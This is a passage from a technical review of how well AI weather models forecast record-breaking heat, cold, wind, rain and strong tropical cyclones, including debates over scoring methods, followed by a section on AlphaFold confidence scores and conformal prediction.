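The researchers trained small neural networks to predict the next point from the current one. After training on both wings, the typical error was below 0.03 on their normalised scale. After training on only one wing, the error in the other was around 0.7, too large for the forecasts to be useful, and the forecasts pointed back towards the wing in the training data. The same three equations apply in both wings, and changing the signs of x and y turns one wing into the other. A network that had learned the equations from one wing would therefore have predicted the other accurately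 too.

The failure was milder when only the tip of one wing was missing. Forecasts there were somewhat reasonable, although the errors were still about ten times as large as elsewhere. Scher and Messori conclude that the network had learned separate rules for different regions rather than a general rule for the whole system.

But Scher and Messori's networks did generalise to conditions missing from the training data in another system they tested, Lorenz-95, in which 40 points around a circle influence their neighbours. For this system they used a different type of network, which applies the same weights at every point on the circle. This may partly explain the result, because anything the network learns at one point also applies at the others.

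### A weather model that had never seen a strong tropical cyclone

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with a real weather model. A gray swan is a physically possible event too rare to appear in the historical record. The experiment used FourCastNet, an early AI model that takes relatively little compute to train, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015.

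Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, are rated by strength from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics roughly corresponds to a storm of Category 3 or above, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5. The researchers trained FourCastNet on five different datasets and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

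| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, leaving all strong tropical cyclones in | About the same |
| All times with a strong tropical cyclone anywhere (also a quarter) | Far too weak, with pressure barely falling below 980 hPa |
| Times with a strong cyclone in the Western Pacific | Western Pacific storms intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
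| Times with a strong cyclone in the North Atlantic | North Atlantic storms intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

They trained each version five times from different random weights and ran it from 51 slightly different starting states per storm, so the differences are unlikely to come from chance in training. The second version rules out the possibility that the third did badly simply because it had less data.

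Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the first two versions took Lee's central pressure below 970 hPa, about a day late. Every forecast from the third version, which was trained without strong cyclones, first weakened the storm, then slowly strengthened it again without taking it below 980 hPa. This version also weakened storms that were already stronger than any in its training data when the forecast started. The behaviour resembles the Lorenz-63 forecasts that pointed back to the familiar wing.

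The three versions scored about equally well on ordinary weather and on weak tropical cyclones. The version that couldn't forecast a major hurricane even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full version did. A developer who looked only at the usual global scores would have had no reason to suspect this weakness.

The training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those in Category 5 cyclones, but they didn't help. Tropical cyclones get their energy from moisture condensing in rising air, whereas storms at higher latitudes get theirs from contrasts between warm and cold air, so low pressure comes with different wind patterns in the two kinds of storm.

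Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. The version trained without strong Western Pacific storms did as well as the full version on three of the 13 Western Pacific storms tested. On the other ten, it did much better than the version trained without any strong cyclones. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the network can indirectly infer location from its input data and could have learned separate rules for each ocean. They attribute the result to cyclones working in much the same way in both oceans.

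Even the full version doesn't seem to have learned the physics thoroughly. In a real cyclone above the lowest part of the atmosphere, the pressure gradient and the speed of the circling wind are nearly in balance. This balance is clear in ERA5, but in FourCastNet's forecasts it broke down within about 200 km of the storm's centre, whether or not the training data had included strong cyclones. The full version's better forecasts therefore came from training on strong storms, not from reproducing this balance better.

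The experiment was limited to one model and to a large gap between the strongest storms in the training data and the test storms, roughly from Category 2 to Category 5. The result for the missing wing tip in Lorenz-63 suggests that a smaller gap would cause smaller errors. Forecasters are also more likely to face a small gap, with a storm slightly stronger than any before it, than a gap of three categories.

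Newer models forecast tropical cyclones better, though not mainly by extrapolating. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI ensemble models on 178 storms. One of them, Google DeepMind's FGN, forecast the storm's position better than the IFS ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 that allowed a comparison. But FGN and GenCast still underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast, and their range of intensities stayed close to that of ERA5, which also underestimates cyclone winds.

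WeatherNext Cyclones, another AI system, largely fixes this problem. Its developers trained it on a dedicated cyclone database as well as atmospheric data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that it predicts intensity better than specialised regional models, even though its input data are much coarser. So much of the earlier weakness on intensity seems to have come from the training data. Better data can fix this for kinds of storms that have happened before, but no such data exist for a storm stronger than any on record.

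### Dubai, April 2024

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about as much as it normally gets in a year and a half. Averaged over a box 100 km wide around the city, rainfall in ERA5 reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value for the same box in the AI models' training data was 33 mm.

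Two AI models forecast the event well anyway. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, at nearly the right time and place. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still predicted over 40 mm. FuXi also got the timing right, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately, so the AI models' success here doesn't show that they are better than physics-based models.

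The study distinguishes two ways a model could forecast such an event. In extrapolation, which the study defines more narrowly than usual, the model learns from weaker storms in the same place and predicts how a stronger one would behave. In translocation, it learns from storms elsewhere that were at least as strong and worked in the same way, and applies this to the new place. Dubai's rain was unprecedented for Dubai, but the training data contained many storms of the same type that were at least as strong, between 20 and 50 degrees north, with up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours.

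To find out which it was, the researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped rainfall at 30 mm in 12 hours in every similar storm outside the Dubai area and left the Dubai data unchanged. They reasoned that the change should make no difference if GraphCast had been extrapolating from local storms. Instead, its rainfall forecast for April 2024 fell to just over 30 mm. It still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its global scores barely changed.

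This is good evidence that what GraphCast learned elsewhere affects its forecasts for Dubai, but weaker evidence that it can't extrapolate. The FourCastNet experiment removed strong storms from the training data, whereas this one replaced heavy rain with false data, which taught the network that storms like this never bring more than 30 mm. Even a network that had originally predicted Dubai's rain by extrapolating might have unlearned how to do so. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without the heavy storms would be a cleaner test, but the researchers considered it too expensive.

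They also looked at the five heaviest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, which brought around 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts gave only 30 to 60 mm, although the training data included a heavier storm. The researchers attribute this partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to smoothing, the tendency of neural networks to blur small, intense features. FuXi, which smooths more at longer lead times, forecast a peak for Dubai of about 25 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, and the latter was well above the local maximum in its training data. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing may have hidden some ability to extrapolate.

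Translocation makes the results of Zhang and colleagues harder to interpret. Their records are local, and a temperature that breaks the record in Siberia is ordinary in many other places. If AI models can borrow from similar events elsewhere, they should have done well on at least some of those records, but they underpredicted them in every climate zone. Perhaps the hotter weather elsewhere developed too differently to help, as with the storms outside the tropics that didn't help FourCastNet. Or perhaps much of the underprediction had little to do with novelty, and the models underestimate most extremes. Separating records that have a stronger counterpart elsewhere from those that don't would help to decide between these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues didn't do this.

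### Hotter than the summer of 2023

AI models sometimes produce higher values than have been observed. In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to estimate how much hotter the summer of 2023 could have been. A hindcast is a forecast made after the event from the conditions at the time. For each day from June to August, they ran 7,424 slightly different 15-day hindcasts and examined the temperatures about ten days ahead.

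Over nearly 98% of the land, the hottest 0.1% of the AI hindcasts exceeded the highest temperature observed in summer 2023. The study did not compare the hindcasts with all-time records or with the training data, which end in 2016. But summer 2023 broke heat records in many parts of the world, so the model almost certainly went beyond its training data in some of them, which means that any soft cap on this model is not a firm limit.

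Much of this is due to the number of hindcasts. With four readings a day, the real summer gave 368 temperatures for each grid cell, while the hindcasts gave 2.7 million, and a larger sample almost always has a higher maximum. When Risser and colleagues compared 58 members of the AI ensemble with the 50 members of the physics-based IFS ensemble, IFS had the higher maximum over about two thirds of the land.

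They also estimated what a much larger IFS ensemble would have produced by fitting a standard statistical formula for extremes to its 50 members. The AI hindcasts were clearly hotter than this estimate over 31% of the land, typically by 1 to 3 °C, and many of the largest discrepancies were in the far north. Part of the difference may come from the formula, because it often underestimated the extremes in the full AI ensemble when they fitted it to the 58 AI members.

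The main evidence that the extra heat is realistic is that 0.6% of observed temperatures fell outside the range of the AI ensemble, compared with about 5.8% for the IFS ensemble. However, a bigger ensemble should leave out far fewer. If the real weather were statistically like one more member, it would fall outside the range of the other 7,424 in only 2 of 7,425 cases, or 0.027% of the time. The actual rate is over 20 times as high, unless the study counted only unusually hot days. The most extreme hindcasts may therefore be a poor guide to how likely such temperatures were.

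Temperature measurements in Greenland suggest that the model's high-latitude heat is realistic. But the summer of 2023 happened only once, so measurements can't show whether it could have been 3 degrees hotter in a particular place. Soil moisture, which helped intensify the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, isn't among the model's inputs.

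## Whether the failure on weather records lies in the models or in the scoring

The main evidence that AI weather models fail on records comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared forecasts for times and places where a record was broken. In October 2026, three studies raised two problems with this kind of comparison. Choosing cases by their outcome favours exaggerated forecasts, and the datasets that researchers treat as the truth differ on which events were records. If these problems explained the whole gap between HRES and the AI models, the gap would not be evidence that AI models extrapolate badly.

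### The forecaster's dilemma

Someone who predicts disaster every day will have been right before every disaster. A critic who checks forecasts only after disasters will therefore rate this person above an honest forecaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that public debate often works this way. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter because they had not warned the public. (The supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.)

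Lerch and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 10,000 random outcomes, in which a third of the variance was predictable. A perfect forecaster predicted exactly that part, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61.

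Choosing cases by outcome also makes an ideal forecast look too cautious. Suppose tomorrow's temperature, in degrees above normal, is the sum of two independent parts:

$$Y = P + U$$

A forecaster can work out $P$ from today's weather but can't know $U$. Both parts follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is the conditional mean, which is the average outcome given what the forecaster knows. Here it equals $P$, because $U$ averages zero. Averaged over all days, the forecast is neither too high nor too low.

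On days that turned out 4 degrees above normal, each part contributed 2 degrees on average, because the two parts have the same distribution. The forecasts for those days therefore averaged 2 degrees above normal, which was 2 degrees too low. For days that turned out 6 degrees above normal, the forecasts were 3 degrees too low on average. The forecaster made no mistake and nothing caps the forecasts, but the shortfall grows on hotter days because the unpredictable part tends to contribute more to them.

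GraphCast and similar models learn by minimising their average error, which pushes their forecasts towards the conditional mean. *Beyond the record*, by Van Velthoven and colleagues, therefore argues that underestimating larger records by more isn't in itself a sign of a cap. The paper generalises the example by proving that, with the forecaster's information held fixed, raising the threshold for what counts as extreme never reduces the expected shortfall of an ideal conditional-mean forecast.

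### How much of the gap this explains

The size of the effect depends on how predictable the weather is. If the predictable part makes up a share $s$ of the variance, the ideal forecast is on average $s$ times the outcome. The worked example set $s$ to one half, which is far too low for temperature two days ahead. Suppose the temperature at some place typically varies by 4 degrees around normal, and two-day forecasts are typically off by 1 degree. The unpredictable share of the variance is then 1/16. On a day 12 degrees above normal, the ideal forecast would on average be 0.75 degrees too low, and each further degree of heat would add only about 0.06 degrees to that shortfall.

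In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist stopped winning on extreme outcomes once most of the variance was predictable. The dilemma should therefore matter least in the first few days of a forecast, where Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap. Record heat may be harder to predict than ordinary weather, so the true shortfall could be larger than in this illustration, but the shortfall should still grow with lead time.

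The dilemma also doesn't explain why HRES did so well. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it shows one way the weather could turn out, not the conditional mean. In the example, such a run would be $P + V$, where $V$ has the same spread as $U$ but is unrelated to it. On days that turned out 4 degrees above normal, $P$ would average 2 as before and $V$ would average 0, so the single run would also fall 2 degrees short on average. Its mean squared error on those days would be 5.5, compared with 4.5 for the conditional mean. It would forecast more records, but often on the wrong days.

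So to do better on observed records, a forecast has to contain more information about the coming weather, lean towards extremes, or have some advantage in the data used for scoring. Being a realistic single run is not enough. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, by Wessel and colleagues, reports that HRES was hotter than the average of the IFS ensemble in more than 80% of heat records in 2022. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to HRES being a single run, which doesn't shrink towards the mean. But a typical single run should be hotter than the ensemble average only about half the time, whether or not a record is broken. Something else must have made HRES hotter, possibly its finer grid, which is also the grid of the dataset they used for scoring.

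### Scores that count false alarms

Scoring every day avoids the dilemma, but ordinary weather then dominates the average. Threshold-weighted scores deal with this by ignoring differences below a threshold fixed in advance, such as the old record. For the CRPS, the usual score for ensembles, this means replacing every forecast or observed value below the threshold $t$ with $t$ itself,

$$v(x) = \max(x, t)$$

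and then calculating the score as usual. Suppose the old record is 40 degrees and three ensemble members forecast 37, 39 and 42. After the replacement they become 40, 40 and 42. If the temperature reaches 43, the score is 1.89, where lower is better. If it reaches only 36, the score is 0.22, a small penalty for the one member that forecast a record.

A forecaster who adds 5 degrees to every ensemble member improves the score on the 43-degree day to 0.89 but worsens it on the 36-degree day to 3.22. Days without a record are far more common, so exaggerating worsens the overall score. In the simulation, a threshold-weighted CRPS ranked the perfect forecaster first again, with a score of 0.018 against the extremist's 0.575.

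*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of score matters for real forecasts. Co-author Zhongwei Zhang also led the study of records that the paper re-examines. The paper compares HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's AI model Aurora on heat, cold and wind records over land in 2022. It scores all four models against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the current weather from which HRES starts.

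When the squared error was calculated only where a record was broken, HRES was generally the best at all lead times, as in the earlier study. When the same forecasts were scored with a threshold-weighted squared error, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. The paper concludes that HRES's advantage on records "appears to be specific to" the first kind of score.

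HRES missed 47% of heat records, and GraphCast missed 70%. But 65% of the heat records HRES forecast didn't happen, compared with 50% of GraphCast's. The table converts the published rates to counts per 100 heat records that occurred.

| Model | Records forecast | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 73 | 11 |
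| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught 23 more records than GraphCast but also gave 69 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice for anyone who considers a miss more than three times as bad as a false alarm. Messori and colleagues describe a study with a similar result for wind and temperature extremes. HRES was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the damage it prevents, and ECMWF's AI model AIFS was more valuable where protection is expensive.

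Neither of the two squared-error scores reflects such preferences. Scoring only observed records gives false alarms no weight. The threshold-weighted version penalizes false alarms more than misses, which few heat-warning services would choose. With an old record of 38 degrees, the penalty is 1 if the forecast is 37 and the temperature reaches 39, but 3 if the forecast is 39 and the temperature reaches 37.

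The table combines lead times from one to ten days. A single run ten days ahead will often put a heatwave in the wrong place, and the part of HRES's error that comes from poor calibration grew sharply with lead time. False alarms therefore explain less of the results for the first few days. At a lead time of one day, HRES also slightly outperformed every AI model on ordinary weather. Part of its early advantage in this study may be unrelated to records, since the analysis used for scoring comes from HRES's own forecasting system.

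### Correcting the forecasts before scoring them

Another approach is to correct each model's systematic errors before comparing the models. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) did this for forecasts from 2020. They used a statistical procedure to turn each single forecast into a set of probabilities, with the constraint that a higher forecast never leads to a lower prediction. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking stayed largely the same for thresholds as high as the old records.

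This result can't rule out the soft cap suspected in the original study. The procedure uses only the order of a model's forecasts, and it fits its correction to the same days it scores. Suppose a capped model forecasts 38.2 degrees before a day of 40 and 38.4 before a day of 43. Its forecasts are in the right order, so the procedure can map 38.4 to about 43, and the score then doesn't reflect the cap. A forecaster working in real time couldn't make that correction, because no day of 43 degrees would have happened yet. The result does show that GraphCast and FuXi are good at predicting which days will be the most extreme.

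### AI ensembles on record heat

Comparing ensembles with each other avoids comparing a conditional mean with a single run. An ensemble can give a record a 20% chance even if the average of its members is well below the record. Wessel and colleagues compared the IFS ensemble with two AI ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2 (the operational name of Google DeepMind's FGN). The forecasts covered all land areas in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. They defined records as Zhang and colleagues had, except that they compared each temperature only with earlier ones at the same time of day.

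When the forecasts were scored against the operational analysis, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, depending on the lead time. The range was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every IFS member predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while GenCast gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

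These miss rates cover only records that happened, so they have the same weakness as the scores under dispute. An ensemble could miss very few records by being very wide. The researchers also tested a statistically corrected version of the IFS ensemble. Weather services routinely make this correction because the raw ensemble is too narrow for temperatures near the ground. The corrected version missed 9% to 16% of records, but it forecast records too often.

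A better measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 for a record and 0 for no record. It covers every day, so it penalises false alarms too. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw IFS ensemble by 24%, GenCast by 21% and the corrected IFS ensemble by 14%. WeatherNext 2 was also well calibrated, with records occurring 0.97 times as often as its probabilities implied, compared with 1.48 times for the raw IFS ensemble.

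The baseline for records in this test ends in 2017, but WeatherNext 2 trained on data up to 2021. Some of the 2022 records may therefore have been cooler than temperatures in its training data, which weakens the test. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that AI models may still be limited in extrapolating, but they found that any such limits didn't make the AI ensembles worse than the physics-based one.

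### Record heat by a wide margin

Van Velthoven and colleagues used a longer baseline, from 1979 to 2021, and examined the effect of moving the threshold beyond the old record. They tested WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast) against the IFS ensemble on a coarse 1.5-degree grid. They measured distance beyond the record in local standard deviations, based on how much the monthly extreme varies from year to year. If a town's hottest June temperature typically varies by 1.5 degrees, two standard deviations beyond the record means 3 degrees above it.

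When heat forecasts were scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles' advantage over the IFS ensemble grew as the threshold moved past the old record. Two days ahead, the four AI ensembles improved on the IFS ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS by 18% to 34% at the old record and by 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond it. Ten days ahead, the improvement was 2% to 10% at the old record and 26% to 46% at two standard deviations beyond it. If AI forecasts had a cap near the old record, one might expect the advantage to shrink past that point.

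However, only 28 combinations of grid cell and time in the year were that hot, too few to show much about how well the models forecast such heat. Most of the AI advantage came from the many cases where the temperature stayed below the threshold. Two days ahead, the IFS ensemble's probabilities implied more than eight times as many of these extreme events as occurred, which worsened its score. On the 28 hot cases, three of the four AI ensembles had a worse threshold-weighted score than the IFS ensemble.

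That doesn't prove that the IFS ensemble is better at forecasting extreme heat, either. An ensemble that predicts such events eight times too often will look good when they happen, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, and a warning service loses credibility without it, but a model could avoid them and still be unable to forecast a temperature far above the old record.

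Even at the old record, where there were 5,129 cases, the source of the advantage differed between models. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement two days ahead came from cases where no record was broken. For the other three AI ensembles this share was between 54% and 58%, so they also did noticeably better when a record was broken.

### Two datasets that disagree about records

Part of the IFS ensemble's apparent excess of extreme heat may come from ERA5. ERA5 uses a version of ECMWF's model that was several years old by 2022, with a 31 km grid, while the operational analysis used the current version with a grid of about 9 km. One may be systematically warmer than the other at a given place, especially in mountains and along coasts, where the finer grid shows more detail. A small, constant difference has little effect on ordinary scores, but it can determine whether an event near the record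 counts as a record.

Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 in 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, using the same ERA5 thresholds for both. Only 317,268 cases were records in both datasets, or 29% of those that were records in at least one. For many of the rest, the other dataset had a record in a neighbouring grid cell or on a nearby day.

The choice of dataset can reverse a ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the same single forecasts for 2020 against both datasets. The table shows the typical error (RMSE) two days ahead, in degrees for temperature and metres per second for wind. It covers the events that count as records in ERA5.

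| Cases | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against analysis | GraphCast, against analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures | 1.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| Heat records | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold records | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| All winds | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Wind records | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For temperature, each model outscores the other when forecasts are checked against the dataset it is closest to, on ordinary weather as well as on records. This version of GraphCast was trained on ERA5 and started its forecasts from it, while HRES started from the operational analysis. The pattern also appeared when the researchers used only cases in which both models forecast a heat record, a check that had favoured HRES in the original study.

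Zhang and colleagues' main comparison scores each model against its own dataset, which is one way to be fair to both. The models are then almost equal on ordinary temperatures, with errors of 0.96 for HRES and 0.98 for GraphCast, but on heat records HRES has an error of 0.87 and GraphCast 1.42. That overstates the difference somewhat, because the records come from ERA5. When the records for HRES are taken from the operational analysis instead, HRES has an error of 1.16. This is 21% more than its error on ordinary temperatures, whereas GraphCast's error rises by 46%. The two figures concern different events, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the choice of dataset accounts for only part of the original gap.

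The same problem affects the results for AI ensembles. When Wessel and colleagues scored against ERA5 instead of the operational analysis, most of the AI advantage on record heat disappeared. WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast still had better Brier scores than the IFS ensemble for forecasts 84 hours ahead (midday UTC), but worse ones at 72 hours (midnight UTC). Both models had extra training on the operational analysis. In 2020, an older GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the IFS ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worst of all against the operational analysis.

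Wessel and colleagues repeated the test at 5,778 weather stations, defining records from each station's own history. WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble's Brier score for record heat by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and GenCast by 7% and 16%. Between 50% and 52% of records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the IFS ensemble. Both gridded datasets use station readings, so the check isn't fully independent, but neither AI model trained on the readings directly. The station results are the best available evidence that the AI advantage on record heat is real, though they also suggest that the operational analysis made it look bigger than it is.

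### Tropical cyclones

The benchmark of AI ensembles by Chalumeau and colleagues shows how models can rank differently on position and intensity for the same storm. For each storm, the researchers turned the ensemble members' forecast positions into a probability map and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. For 2021 to 2023, GenCast beat the IFS ensemble on 68% of 106 storms, and FourCastNet 3, a newer relative of the model in the experiment on strong cyclones, did so on 58%. In 2025, the operational GenCast beat the IFS ensemble on 78% of storms, somewhat less often than FGN did.

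FGN was also best at locating the strongest winds within a storm. To separate location from strength, the researchers compared the windiest tenth of the area in each model with the windiest tenth in the operational analysis, regardless of the actual wind speeds. But the IFS ensemble came closer on peak wind speed than either FGN or GenCast. So the AI models usually put extreme storms in the right place but made them too weak.

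The benchmark includes only storms that reached hurricane strength, so it doesn't penalise a model for predicting cyclones that never formed. The position score also leaves out ensemble members that lost the storm. FGN lost it less often than the IFS ensemble, so this omission probably doesn't explain FGN's advantage. In TCBench, another 2026 benchmark, a US physics-based ensemble forecast cyclone tracks better than the AI ensembles tested, but TCBench used different models, seasons and scores.

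### What the evidence supports for heat, cold, wind and rain

In the most recent review, Messori and colleagues concluded that physics-based models still have the advantage on record-breaking events, and that AI models underestimate both how often records fall and by how much. They searched the literature at the end of October 2026 and selected 73 papers, only a handful of which dealt with such events. The review excludes preprints, and therefore all the October studies. Nearly all the record evaluations it covers tested AI models that produce a single forecast. One exception is an AI ensemble that gave better probabilities than the ECMWF ensemble for the June 2023 heatwave in northern China, although the averages of both ensembles were too cool in the northeast. Messori and colleagues write that they would not be surprised by further gains for AI models.

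The review and the October studies are compatible on heat because they mostly concern different kinds of model. Single AI forecasts are too low for record heat, partly because the models are trained to predict an average. AI ensembles now give better probabilities of record heat than the IFS ensemble, at least up to five days ahead and in 2022, the one year tested in detail. Nobody has shown that these ensembles can forecast heat far above the old record, and the early advantage of HRES over single AI forecasts still lacks a full explanation.

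The evidence on extreme cold is in one way better for AI. Van Velthoven and colleagues found 203 cases at least two standard deviations colder than the old record, and all four AI ensembles did better than the IFS ensemble on those cases two days ahead. WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted score on them was 0.38 degrees, compared with 0.74 for the IFS ensemble. The extreme cold occurred in all of these cases, so the advantage didn't come from avoiding false alarms. But many of the cases may be neighbouring grid cells in the same cold spell. When the forecasts were scored against the operational analysis, only WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead at all distances from the old record and all lead times. No comparable check against station data exists for cold.

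The original finding holds up best for wind. HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on observed wind records, whichever dataset was used to select the events or measure the errors. In the study by Biegert and colleagues, HRES caught 38% of wind records and GraphCast only 9%. Of the wind records each model forecast, 38% came true for HRES and 32% for GraphCast. For Aurora the figure was 64%, but it caught only 10% of the records. The AI models did better than HRES in only one selection of events, those where both they and HRES forecast a wind record, and only when errors were measured against ERA5.

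AI ensembles did better on wind than single AI forecasts, but not consistently. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four of them. For forecasts two days ahead, at the level of the old record, three beat the IFS ensemble by 16% to 19%, while the fourth, GenCast-mini, was 29% worse. For forecasts ten days ahead, at two standard deviations beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen still beat the IFS ensemble on both the threshold-weighted CRPS and the Brier score.

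The evidence is thinnest for record rain. When Biegert and colleagues compared corrected forecasts, they included 24-hour rainfall from HRES, GraphCast and FuXi, with thresholds as high as the old records. They found the AI models more informative about extremes in most settings. But the correction hides any tendency to forecast too little rain, and the main results rely on ERA5's rainfall data, which Zhang and colleagues had avoided because the data have regional biases. The other global studies of records left rain out, and results for individual storms are mixed. GraphCast predicted Dubai's April 2024 rain well. For the July 2021 storm in Henan, which broke China's record for rain in one hour, it predicted the place and timing better than HRES when the forecast started a few days before the event. But it underestimated how much rain would fall even when the forecast started as the storm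 began, and HRES predicted the amount better.

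## Whether a model's own confidence can replace a score

Nobody can score a forecast of next year's weather records today, and laboratories will never measure most of the proteins in the AlphaFold database. A model's confidence estimate is also a prediction, and its accuracy is known only for the kinds of case on which someone has checked it. If such estimates were reliable in every case, a biologist could use any prediction with a high pLDDT, however unusual the protein, and a forecaster could rely on the spread of an ensemble.

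### How AlphaFold learns to estimate its errors

In AlphaFold 2, a small network calculates pLDDT from the main network's final internal values. It was trained on proteins with measured structures, for which the true LDDT was known. AlphaFold 3 needed an extra procedure because a diffusion model is trained to remove noise one step at a time and normally produces no finished structure during training. Abramson and colleagues therefore generated complete structures in larger steps than usual, compared them with the measured ones, and used the errors to train the confidence network.

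Since the confidence estimate and the structure come from the same internal values, both can be wrong together. If the main network processes an unfamiliar protein like a familiar one, those values may contain nothing the small network can use to detect the error. This may partly explain why AlphaFold sometimes predicts structure with high confidence in disordered regions.

The comparison on 10,215 protein chains showed that pLDDT is very well calibrated on average. In a similar test by Jumper and colleagues, chains with a pLDDT of 90 had a true score of about 88.6 on average. AlphaFold 3's confidence also tracked its accuracy on recent structures, but that test set included close relatives of proteins in the training data.

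Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration on unfamiliar proteins. Suppose 1,000 predictions all have a pLDDT of 90. The true score averages 91 for 950 familiar proteins and 71 for 50 unfamiliar ones. The overall average is 90, so the calibration looks perfect, even though confidence is on average 19 points too high for the unfamiliar proteins.

### Turning past errors into a guarantee

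Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, produces error bars with a mathematical guarantee and works with any model. It needs a set of calibration cases, which have known outcomes and played no part in training. The user calculates the model's error on each of these $n$ cases and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To cover the true value with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval around a new prediction $\hat y$ is

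$$\hat y \pm e_{(k)}, \qquad k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

where $e_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest error and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose a temperature forecast was off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5 degrees on nine calibration days. For 90% coverage, $k$ is 0.9 × 10, or 9, and the ninth smallest error is 2.5. If tomorrow's forecast is 31 degrees, the interval runs from 28.5 to 33.5.

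The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If tomorrow is the same kind of day as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so it has a nine in ten chance of being no larger than 2.5. This argument applies to any model, though a bad model gets wide intervals.

It does depend on exchangeability, which means that reordering the ten days wouldn't change their joint probability. A record heatwave breaks this condition if the calibration days were all ordinary. The forecast error for the heatwave day is then no longer equally likely to have any rank among the ten, and may well be the largest.

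The guarantee also holds only on average over cases. Heat records made up 0.09% of the land temperatures in 2020, so the intervals could miss all of them and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that, for continuous data, it is impossible to guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the distribution.

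Even for ordinary days, the number of calibration cases limits the confidence level a user can choose. Nine errors aren't enough for a 95% interval, because $k$ would be 10 and there is no tenth error. A 99.9% interval needs at least 999 calibration cases. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), the method fails beyond this limit because it would have to extrapolate past the largest error in the sample. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) reaches higher confidence levels by fitting a standard curve for extreme values to the largest errors and using it to estimate still larger ones. This works only if errors too rare to have appeared in the sample follow the same curve.

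### Reweighting the calibration cases

Sometimes the new cases are of the same kinds as the calibration cases but come in different proportions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the guarantee. Each calibration case gets a weight $w(x_i)$, which is how common such inputs are among the new cases divided by how common they are in the calibration data. Its share of the total is then

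$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)}$$

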